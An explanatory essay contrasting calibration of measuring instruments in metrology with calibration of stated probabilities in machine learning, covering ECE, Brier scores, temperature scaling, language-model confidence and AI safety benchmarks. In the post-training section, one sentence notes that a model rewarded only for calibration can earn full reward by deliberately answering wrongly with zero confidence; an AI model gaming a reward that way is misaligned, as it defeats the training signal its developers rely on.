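# Two meanings of calibration: measuring instruments and stated probabilities

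## What it means to calibrate a measuring instrument

Calibration has two established meanings. In metrology, the science of measurement, it is an operation that relates what an instrument shows to known reference values, so that people can turn a reading into a measurement result. In statistics and machine learning, it is a property of stated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. People who measure AI systems use the word both ways, often without saying which they mean. "Instrument calibration" is a convenient name for the first meaning and "probability calibration" for the second.

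Instrument calibration has an official definition in the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), a dictionary of measurement terms. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the VIM for eight international bodies, including the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). The third edition came out in 2008, and OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) is the same text with minor corrections.

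### The definition

The definition uses a few other terms. An indication is the value an instrument shows before anyone corrects it. A measurement standard is a reference with a known value and a stated uncertainty, such as a bath of water held at 50 °C or a steel block of certified length. Measurement uncertainty is a number that describes the spread of values one could reasonably attribute to the thing measured, given the available information. Metrologists often express it as a standard deviation, called the standard uncertainty. They may instead give the half-width of an interval and its coverage probability, which is the stated probability that the interval contains the true value. The committee advises against calling this interval a "confidence interval" because statisticians already use that term for something else.

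Entry 2.39 defines calibration as a two-step operation carried out under specified conditions. First, someone presents standards to the instrument and relates the standards' values to the resulting indications, including the uncertainties of both. Then they use this information "to establish a relation for obtaining a measurement result from an indication", in the words of OIML's text.

The first step goes from known values to readings, and the second goes from a reading to an unknown value, which is what the user of an instrument needs. The second step is not always possible. Water is densest near 4 °C, so a thermometer filled with water would stand at about the same height at 2 °C and at 6 °C, and nobody could tell the two temperatures apart from the height alone, however carefully they had tested the thermometer in reference baths. Even with a good instrument, repeated readings vary a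 little, so one reading corresponds to a range of values. On a graph of results against readings, a calibration is therefore a band, and the width of the band at a given reading is the uncertainty that the instrument contributes.

Three notes follow the definition. The first lists the forms a calibration may take: a statement, a function, a diagram, a curve, a table, or sometimes just a correction to add or multiply by, with its uncertainty. The second is a warning against confusing calibration with verification or with adjustment of the instrument, which people often mislabel "self-calibration". According to the third, many people take the first step alone to be calibration. That reading fits the definition in the VIM's 1993 edition, which covers only the relation between indicated values and standards. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues,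 2001) reproduces that definition. The 1993 edition mentioned using the relation to assign values or work out corrections only in a note.

### A thermometer, worked through

Suppose that a technician puts a digital thermometer into three reference baths.

| Bath (°C) | Reading | Error of the reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| 50 | 50.90 | +0.90 |
| 100 | 101.40 | +1.40 |

The readings lie on a straight line: reading = 0.40 + 1.01 × temperature. Two baths would have been enough to fix the line, so the technician uses the third to check that the thermometer's response is linear. In the second step, the technician solves the formula for temperature: temperature = (reading − 0.40) / 1.01. Later the thermometer shows 37.77 in a liquid of unknown temperature. Subtracting 0.40 leaves 37.37, and dividing by 1.01 gives 37.00 °C.

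A result also needs an uncertainty. Let the standard uncertainty of the bath temperatures be 0.02 °C and that of repeated readings 0.05 °C, and ignore the uncertainty of the fitted line. Independent contributions combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.02² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.054 °C

Metrologists usually multiply this standard uncertainty by a coverage factor of two, which Phillips and colleagues describe as the national and international default. That gives an expanded uncertainty of about 0.11 °C. The full result is 37.00 ± 0.11 °C, with a coverage probability of about 95% if the possible values follow a roughly normal distribution.

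The thermometer is now calibrated, but it still reads 0.77 too high in that liquid because calibration didn't alter the device. It changed what the owner can infer from the readings.

Adjustment is different from calibration. The technician would alter the zero point and the scale inside the device until it showed 37.00 at 37.00 °C. The old formula would then introduce an error, because it would convert the new reading to (37.00 − 0.40) / 1.01, or 36.24 °C. An adjusted instrument therefore needs a fresh calibration. People in workshops use the word "calibration" more loosely. Phillips and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), count adjustment among the activities that a calibration may include, but they ask that the report then give the estimated systematic error as zero, along with the remaining uncertainty.

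Verification means providing objective evidence that an item meets specified requirements. Suppose a buyer requires errors of no more than 1 °C. The error of this thermometer is 0.40 + 0.01 × temperature, so, ignoring uncertainty, it passes up to 60 °C and fails above that. With an uncertainty of 0.11 °C, the verdict is unclear between about 49 and 71 °C. This is why Phillips and colleagues want the report to include a decision rule, which states how to account for uncertainty when judging conformity. A pass means that the error is tolerable, but it doesn't give the buyer a formula for removing the error.

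### Where a calibration holds

The phrase "under specified conditions" is an important part of the definition. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the conditions in the definition of the measurand (the quantity to be measured), the conditions under which the calibration is valid, and the conditions in which someone later uses the instrument. NIST's results for a gauge block, a block of precisely known length, are valid only at exactly 20 °C. No laboratory holds exactly that temperature, so everyone who uses the block must allow for the difference. A factory may prefer a calibration that covers wider conditions, such as a range of room temperatures for a voltmeter, so that workers can take the uncertainty straight from the report.

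When the instrument is used outside the valid conditions, the figures in the report are not enough. The user then has to work out how the error and the uncertainty change, using a physical model, the manufacturer's specifications or expert judgement. Phillips and colleagues hold that this always increases the uncertainty.

Their most instructive example is a hand-held micrometer calibrated by measuring flat, parallel gauge blocks. This does not calibrate it for measuring the diameter of a ball. A large flat block touches all of both micrometer faces, but a ball touches each face at a single point, and measuring the blocks doesn't show whether the faces are flat and parallel enough to measure a ball accurately. A calibration can therefore fail to cover a new kind of object even when the instrument, the unit and the range of lengths stay the same.

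### Traceability

The temperature of the bath in the thermometer example was known only because someone had measured it with a better thermometer, which someone else had calibrated. A measurement result has metrological traceability when a documented, unbroken chain of such calibrations connects it to a reference. The reference may be a measurement standard, a measurement procedure, or the definition of a unit as a laboratory realises it in practice. Traceability is a property of the result, not of the instrument, even if the instrument has a calibration sticker.

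Uncertainty grows along the chain because each link adds its own uncertainty to that of the links before it. If the national laboratory's value has a standard uncertainty of 0.004 °C, a commercial laboratory's comparison adds 0.010 °C, and drift and unevenness in the technician's bath add 0.017 °C, the running total goes from 0.004 to 0.011 to 0.020 °C, provided the contributions are independent. The thermometer's own scatter of 0.05 °C brings it to 0.054 °C. The total is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions, so another link can never reduce it. The technician could average hundreds of readings to bring the effect of the thermometer's scatter close to zero, but the 0.020 °C accumulated up to the bath would remain. Phillips and colleagues give a physical reason for the growth, which is that the measurand is defined under ideal conditions and each new comparison falls short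 of them.

The traceability chain makes measurement results comparable. In an example from OIML's text, the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable because both results trace back to the same metre. The committee also states that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for a given purpose, or that nobody along the chain made a mistake.

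### Calibration as modelling

The VIM is a dictionary, and its definition of calibration doesn't explain what justifies trusting the relation that a calibration establishes. The philosopher Eran Tal takes up that question in *Calibration* (2017). His work is part of a wave of scholarship on how measurement depends on theoretical modelling, which he surveys in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (2013). Tal starts from the distinction between instrument indications and measurement outcomes, as Venner recounts in *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement* (2022). An indication is a final state of the apparatus, such as the digits 37.77. An outcome is a claim about the object, such as that the liquid is at 37.00 °C, give or take 0.11.

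On Tal's account, a model of the measuring process connects an instrument's indications to a measurement outcome. Calibrating the instrument means building such models, deriving predictions from them and testing those predictions. The outcome is the range of values that makes the models predict best and agree best with one another.

Even a simple thermometer calibration relies on several modelling assumptions. The technician assumed a straight line between the baths, a uniform temperature within each bath, and a reading that depended on nothing that varied except temperature. The technician also assumed that the thermometer under test and the one that certified the bath respond to the same quantity. If they respond to different quantities, a difference between their readings is not an error in either thermometer.

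That last assumption can fail. Phillips and colleagues describe three ways of measuring the diameter of a drilled hole: a micrometer that touches two points, a coordinate measuring machine that fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge that finds the largest cylinder that fits in the hole. No real hole is perfectly round, so the three methods give different numbers, and would do so even with better instruments. One can treat the differences as errors to correct or as signs that the methods measure three different quantities. Deciding between these interpretations requires more than the readings. It also requires a fuller definition of "diameter" and a model of how each method relates to it.

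Tal's account adds a justification for the second step of the VIM's definition and lists ways that step can fail. It departs from the VIM on measurement standards, which the committee included in the definition. Tal argues that calibration is possible without them, though they help keep large networks of measurements coherent. His argument has some force, because the value of a standard is itself a result of modelling.

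Models can agree with one another and all be wrong. Tal's answer to this objection has to be that the models are tested by predicting readings that nobody has yet taken, under varying conditions. How well this protects against a shared mistake depends on how different the methods are. Three thermometers that work on the same principle can share a fault that a thermometer working on a different principle would expose. For everyday work, establishing traceability to an agreed standard takes far less work than this kind of testing, so it is reasonable for the VIM to define calibration that way.

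### Quantities, categories and the fourth edition

In the third edition of the VIM, measurement applies only to quantities. These include ordinal quantities, which people can rank but not meaningfully subtract. One of the VIM's examples is abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. Quantities don't include categories such as the colour of a paint sample, which the VIM calls nominal properties. Finding out which category something belongs to is called an examination, so by these definitions a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is examining them, not measuring them.

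The voting draft of the fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* keeps the existing definition of measurement, which excludes nominal properties. It adds a chapter on nominal properties, with separate entries for the uncertainty, traceability and calibration of examinations, and moves ordinary calibration into a chapter with measurement standards and traceability.

The harder dispute was over measurement uncertainty. One of the JCGM's two working groups wanted to define it in words, roughly as the doubt about a value that remains after measuring, instead of as a mathematical parameter. According to JCGM's *Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology 28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people gave opinions at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds favoured the change, and half also wanted more justification before forming a view. The group that drafts the VIM kept the old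 definition.

On 23 January 2026 the JCGM agreed to send the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote, with only editorial changes still possible. BIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* confirms that the draft was sent, and ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, held their ballot from 21 April to 14 July. The JCGM does not appear to have announced a result, and it next meets on 22 January 2027. ISO lists the new edition as not published, and the third edition remains current until it is.

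## What it means for probabilities to be calibrated

No international committee looks after the vocabulary of probability calibration, but the definition is short. A model is calibrated if, for every value c, a share c of the answers to which it assigns confidence c are correct. Confidence here means the probability that the model gives to its own answer being correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as an equation, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

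P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

Calibration applies to a collection of answers, because a single answer given with a confidence of 0.7 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that 0.7 was the wrong confidence. If a model gives ten such answers and seven are right, it is calibrated at that level. A model can be calibrated on one set of questions and poorly calibrated on another.

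### Reliability, realism and calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance of rain. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a score for checking such forecasts, and machine-learning researchers still use it. From the 1960s on, psychologists asked people general-knowledge questions and had them say how sure they were of each answer. They mostly found that people were too sure.

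In 1961 the psychologists Adams and Adams wrote of the "realism" of confidence judgments, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy called much the same property "reliability". By 1982 Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues had used "calibration" in the title of a review of the psychological research, and the statistician Philip Dawid had published "The Well-Calibrated Bayesian". Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows the rules of probability, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. That certainty rests on the forecaster's own assumptions, so it is not evidence that the forecasts will match events.

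"Realism" has largely dropped out of use since then. "Reliability" is still the usual term in meteorology, and it survives in machine learning in the term "reliability diagram". *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 metrics for calibration, and about ten new ones have appeared every year since Guo and colleagues' paper.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

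A model rarely gives exactly the same confidence to many answers, so researchers group the answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at the mean confidence of its bin, because the midpoint can mislead when most of the answers are near one end. The standard diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may come from very few answers.

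The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × weight |
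| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. The formula uses absolute values, so these opposite errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Why a perfect score can be worthless

The model was right 74 times out of 100. If it had given every answer a confidence of 0.74, all the answers would fall in a single bin with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE would be zero. But the user couldn't tell from the confidence scores which answers to double-check.

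The constant model lacks discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call this metacognitive sensitivity and treat it as separate from calibration. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would make a calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC.

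Neither number is enough alone, so researchers also report a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score only by stating the probability it actually holds. One example is the Brier score, the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If the true chance of being right is q and the stated confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

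Here are three ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers:

| Confidences | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.194 |
| 0.74 throughout | 0.74 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.192 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 (corrected) | 0.74 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.187 |

Accuracy is the same in every row. ECE doesn't distinguish the last two rows, but the Brier score does, because it improves with both calibration and discrimination. It also rates the constant model slightly better than the original, whose miscalibration worsens its score slightly more than its weak discrimination improves it. So a proper scoring rule doesn't always reveal a constant model's lack of discrimination, and it helps to report AUROC as well.

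The problem also arises with real models. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, took a popular image classifier with an accuracy of 85.14% and replaced all its confidences with one number, estimated from 10,000 held-out images. On 40,000 other images, the ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, well below the 2.59% that a standard correction method achieved. Accuracy didn't change, but the Brier score got worse, rising from 0.227 to 0.275. The result would have looked like a record in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, and Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers report mainly those two measures.

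ECE also weights a gap of 0.05 equally at every level of confidence. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that the same gap has very different consequences at different levels. At a confidence of 0.55, a gap of 0.05 means that the model errs 50% of the time instead of the implied 45%. At 0.95, it means that the model errs 10% of the time instead of 5%, twice as often as the user expected. They also prove that ECE can stay tiny while a wrong answer has a confidence arbitrarily close to 1. A low ECE therefore gives little protection to anyone who acts without checking whenever confidence is high.

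### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. If all 100 answers in the example went into one bin, the mean confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, so the ECE would be 0.04 instead of 0.08. Merging bins never raises the ECE, and lowers it when overconfidence in one bin offsets underconfidence in another.

When bins are narrow, each holds few answers, so its accuracy is partly luck. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) sorts nine answers into five bins and gets an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.104. With ten bins, the same answers give about 0.18. One answer has a confidence of exactly 0.70, on the boundary between two bins, and moving it from the lower bin to the upper one raises the ECE to about 0.24.

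Small samples also push ECE upwards. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 25 answers, all with a confidence of 0.8, chance alone makes the observed accuracy differ from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average. ECE ignores the sign of the difference, so this noise doesn't average out to zero. With 2,500 answers, the average difference drops to about 0.006. In the worked example, a calibrated model would on average get 54 of the 60 high-confidence answers right, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so the observed 48 is hard to attribute to chance. It would get 24 of the other 40 right, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the observed 26 is within the range expected by chance. Lane describes a general remedy called bootstrapping, which involves drawing many new samples from the data with replacement, recomputing the metric each time, and reporting how much it varies.

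The standard ECE also uses only the probability of the model's top answer. Pavlovic describes two vision models that assign the same probability to "no creature" in front of a car but split the rest differently between "person" and "animal". ECE treats their outputs as identical, although the difference would matter to a driver. Stricter definitions require every class's probability to match its frequency, but checking this takes far more data.

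### Guo and colleagues and temperature scaling

The 2017 paper made calibration a mainstream topic in deep learning. Guo and colleagues tested image classifiers on six data sets, including CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 categories) and ImageNet (1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories). They also tested text classifiers on news articles and film reviews. ECE was typically between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an ECE of 4.85%, while a more accurate modern network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.53%.

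Guo and colleagues suggest that training makes large networks overconfident. A classifier learns by minimising a loss that falls as the probability it gives the correct label rises. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and this confidence carries over to new examples, on which it still makes mistakes. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks trained with weaker regularisation (the penalties that restrain a network during training), but Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

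They recommended temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax step. With two classes and logits of 3 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.95 without scaling and 0.82 with T = 2. Researchers choose the T that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out examples with known labels. Scaling doesn't change which class scores highest for any input, so accuracy stays the same.

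| Data set | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| 20 News (articles) | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters (articles) | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

More flexible methods often did worse. One that fitted a full matrix of parameters raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 25.49%, because it had too many parameters for the held-out data. Temperature scaling is a form of recalibration, which maps a model's confidences to values that better match its accuracy. This is somewhat like the second step of calibrating an instrument, which maps indications to results.

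The claim that bigger and more accurate networks are worse calibrated does not hold in general. According to Lane's summary of *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021), a network's structure affects its calibration more than its size does, and recent designs, especially those without convolutions (filters that slide across an image), are among the best calibrated. However, the classifier that Chidambaram and Ge tested is of this newer kind, and it had a higher ECE on ImageNet than both ImageNet networks in the 2017 paper.

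### Three sources of confidence in a language model

An image classifier outputs a probability for each class. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers have several ways of deriving its confidence in an answer.

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives the tokens A to D. Free text is harder because, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, these are the probabilities of tokens, not the probability that the answer is correct. A model may split its probability among several wordings of the same correct answer. One workaround is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the token "true", which researchers call P(True).

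A second approach is to ask a model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. Steyvers and Peters note that this resembles a theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the answers that come to mind agree. Asking repeatedly takes more computation, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time will look certain.

Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in its reply, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". It requires no access to the model's internals, so it suits commercial systems that don't reveal token probabilities. But it can be nearly uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

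Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence does. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that verbal confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned on human feedback. These findings are compatible because the first concerns discrimination and the second concerns calibration.

### The effect of post-training

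Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measures how this second stage affects calibration by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Using token probabilities, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned ones. The tuned models' ECE rose to 0.22 in the chat format, in which the model answers as an assistant. Accuracy rose from 68% to 73%.

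The change in ECE varied a lot between models. ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

Verbal percentages looked much worse, with an average ECE of 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. But in this test each model had to rate all four options separately, including the three wrong ones. A model that rated every option at 86% would have an ECE of 0.61. The 0.61 average therefore shows that the models give high ratings to whatever answer they are asked about, and it isn't comparable with an ECE computed only on the answers the models chose.

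Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also moved the answer from the assistant's part of the conversation to the user's without changing its content. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's part, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with verbal percentages and 27 with verbal labels such as "very high". Since the answers were identical, that difference can't reflect how likely they were to be correct. All six models are small by current standards, and the size of the effect may be different in the largest commercial models.

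The reward used in training is one likely cause of the damage to calibration. Many developers use reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, so a guess gets the same reward whether the model states it confidently or hesitantly. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), such training is known to worsen calibration. Some researchers therefore add a Brier score for the stated confidence to the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) cautions against rewarding calibration alone, because a model can then get the full reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

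### How well stated confidence matches results

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished four-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

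The benchmark's headline finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak because the two leading models both had a Brier score of 0.103, and the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination and accuracy. Five models scored worse than random guessing at a stated 25%, which scores 0.1875, but that doesn't prove they were miscalibrated. A model that was right half the time and always stated 50% would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.25, which is also worse than guessing. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare mean confidence with accuracy, which is better evidence of miscalibration and shows that Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

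The mismatch was larger in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then try to solve them. After conjectures that were already settled or badly worded were removed, 87 remained. The model's mean stated probability for these was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

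The model's probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be 0.2 higher or lower. The design also made overconfidence more likely, because a list of problems that a model expects to solve will contain many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The study has no data on problems that the model rated below 50%.

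Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, based on 2,500 expert-written questions, has the newest published figures for a wide range of models. It uses root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does because it squares the gaps before averaging them. In late November 2026, the leading entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. The next two entries were almost equally accurate, at 46.50% and 46.44%, but had calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

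When the test came out in early 2025, models had calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. Much of the improvement in calibration since then could be a result of higher accuracy. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 85% if it got 5% of the questions right and 35% if it got 55% right, but its confidence would be no more informative in the second case.

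Measured calibration also depends on the choice of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the joint leaders on ConfidenceBench, had calibration errors of 46% and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam in February 2026, according to figures reproduced in the encyclopedia article of the same name. The organisers had accepted only questions that several leading models of the time answered incorrectly, which tends to select questions that models get wrong with confidence.

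## How the shared word misleads in AI measurement

Calling a thermometer calibrated and calling a forecaster calibrated are different kinds of claim.

| | Instrument calibration | Probability calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is calibrated | A measuring instrument | The probabilities that a model or person states |
| Reference | Measurement standards with known values and uncertainties | How often the answers turn out to be right |
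| Operation or quality | An operation that someone carries out | A quality that the probabilities have to some degree |
| Output | A relation for getting results from indications, with an uncertainty | A reliability diagram, or an error figure such as ECE |
| What "calibrated" entitles one to conclude | Readings can be converted into results under the stated conditions | About 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, on questions like those tested |

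Most of the trouble comes from using the same word for an operation and a quality. An instrument counts as calibrated once someone has compared it with standards and documented the result, however far off it reads, so the thermometer that read 0.77 °C too high was calibrated. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that even the caesium clocks that serve as primary standards of time tick at slightly different rates. Clocks calibrated against different primary standards still agree, because metrologists allow for the differences.

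A model counts as calibrated only if its probabilities match what happens. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe calibration as a comparison between the real world and the world that the model's probabilities imply. The better the calibration, the harder it is for a statistical test to tell the two apart. Suppose a researcher compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, finds a gap of 30 percentage points and publishes the full curve. Measuring and reporting an instrument's errors in this way would be most of a calibration, but the model's gap is evidence that it is miscalibrated.

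### Three uses in one review

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether a model behaves harmfully. The paper borrows from safety engineering and measurement theory, and it uses "calibrated" in three ways.

When Yu and colleagues discuss risk, they ask for calibrated probabilities. They found that 166 of the benchmarks they examined (79%) rely mainly or wholly on a pass-fail rate, and they object to reading such a rate as the probability of harm in deployment. If a model complies with five of 100 harmful prompts, 5% is an observed frequency for those prompts. It is a calibrated probability for deployment only if the model complies with harmful prompts about that often there too. Yu and colleagues therefore mean something close to probability calibration, although they also want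 the estimate to account for changing conditions and for failures that tend to occur together. Their 79% includes every benchmark that relies mainly or wholly on a pass-fail rate, whether or not its designers confused a frequency with a probability.

Yu and colleagues ask for "traceable calibration", a phrase from metrology. Temperatures are comparable because their scales are anchored to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Toxicity scores have no such anchor, so nobody knows whether halving a score halves users' exposure to harm. Yu and colleagues cite MEDFAIR, a benchmark that links fairness metrics to established measures of clinical performance, as a rare attempt to supply one. But traceability in metrology requires a whole chain of calibrations, and MEDFAIR would provide only one link.

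They also propose a "calibrated frequency":

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 95.1% of the hate and toxicity prompts in the AIR 2024 benchmark. This category had a prevalence of 0.14% in WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. Multiplying the 4.9% of prompts that the model did not refuse by 0.14% gives about 0.007%, or 7 in every 100,000 queries.

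The last two rows of the published table don't follow from the formula. For violence and extremism, the printed inputs give 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content they give 0.0090, but the printed result is 0.0012. The review's appendix has the full results for 20 models, and these show what went wrong: the two categories' refusal rates and results have changed places, while the prevalences have stayed put. These are the values with the appendix's refusal rates:

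| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

The general point still holds, because categories with similar refusal rates still have very different exposures. But the main text repeats the wrong figure for violence, which makes violence look about 170 times as common as hate and toxicity, when the corrected ratio is about 17.

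The arithmetic is reasonable if the benchmark's prompts resemble what real users ask in each category, but it isn't calibration in either established sense. Nobody compared the product with the rate of harmful replies in an actual deployment, which would test it as a probability. Nobody applied the method to systems with known exposure rates either, which would be like checking an instrument against standards. "Prevalence-weighted frequency" would be a more accurate name. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and that they are not seeking precise estimates, yet they present the same multiplication as an example of traceable calibration.

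They also write that the method preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it can be false for totals. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85% of prompts across the four categories, and the smaller Llama 3 model refused 83%. But when their calibrated frequencies are added up, Opus has the higher exposure, 0.020 against 0.014, because it refused fewer of the sexual prompts, which are by far the most common in real use.

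The review defines a "calibrated risk" as the failure rate multiplied by prevalence and severity. In its example, a platform with 1,000 daily users has an estimated liability for copyright infringement of about $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues set the size of an award at $31,591, the centre of past awards on a logarithmic scale. But an expected loss requires the ordinary mean, which a few huge awards pull upwards. If the logarithms of awards follow the bell curve suggested by the review's cutpoints, the mean is about 13 times higher, and the liability exceeds $100,000. Yu and colleagues offer the $10,000 figure only as an illustration, but a reader could easily take "calibrated" to mean that someone had checked it against real losses.

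### Looser uses

Yu and colleagues call a score calibrated when it incorporates real-world prevalence. Seven years earlier, *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) had used the word for almost the reverse procedure, which removes the effect of prevalence from precision, the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct. For example, a fraud detector might catch 80% of frauds and wrongly flag 1% of honest transactions. Among 10,000 transactions with 100 frauds, it raises 80 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so its precision is 0.45. If half the transactions were frauds, its precision would be 0.99. "Calibrated precision" is the precision the detector would have at a fixed reference share of frauds, so a firm can use it to compare months in which fraud was rare with months in which it was common.

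Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, wants benchmarks to be "well-calibrated" proxies, meaning that success on them correlates with success elsewhere. A high score on ImageNet, for example, is interesting mainly because it suggests that a model can handle other images too. This property is usually called external or predictive validity. Checking it requires data on how models perform outside the test, which reliability diagrams and measurement standards don't provide.

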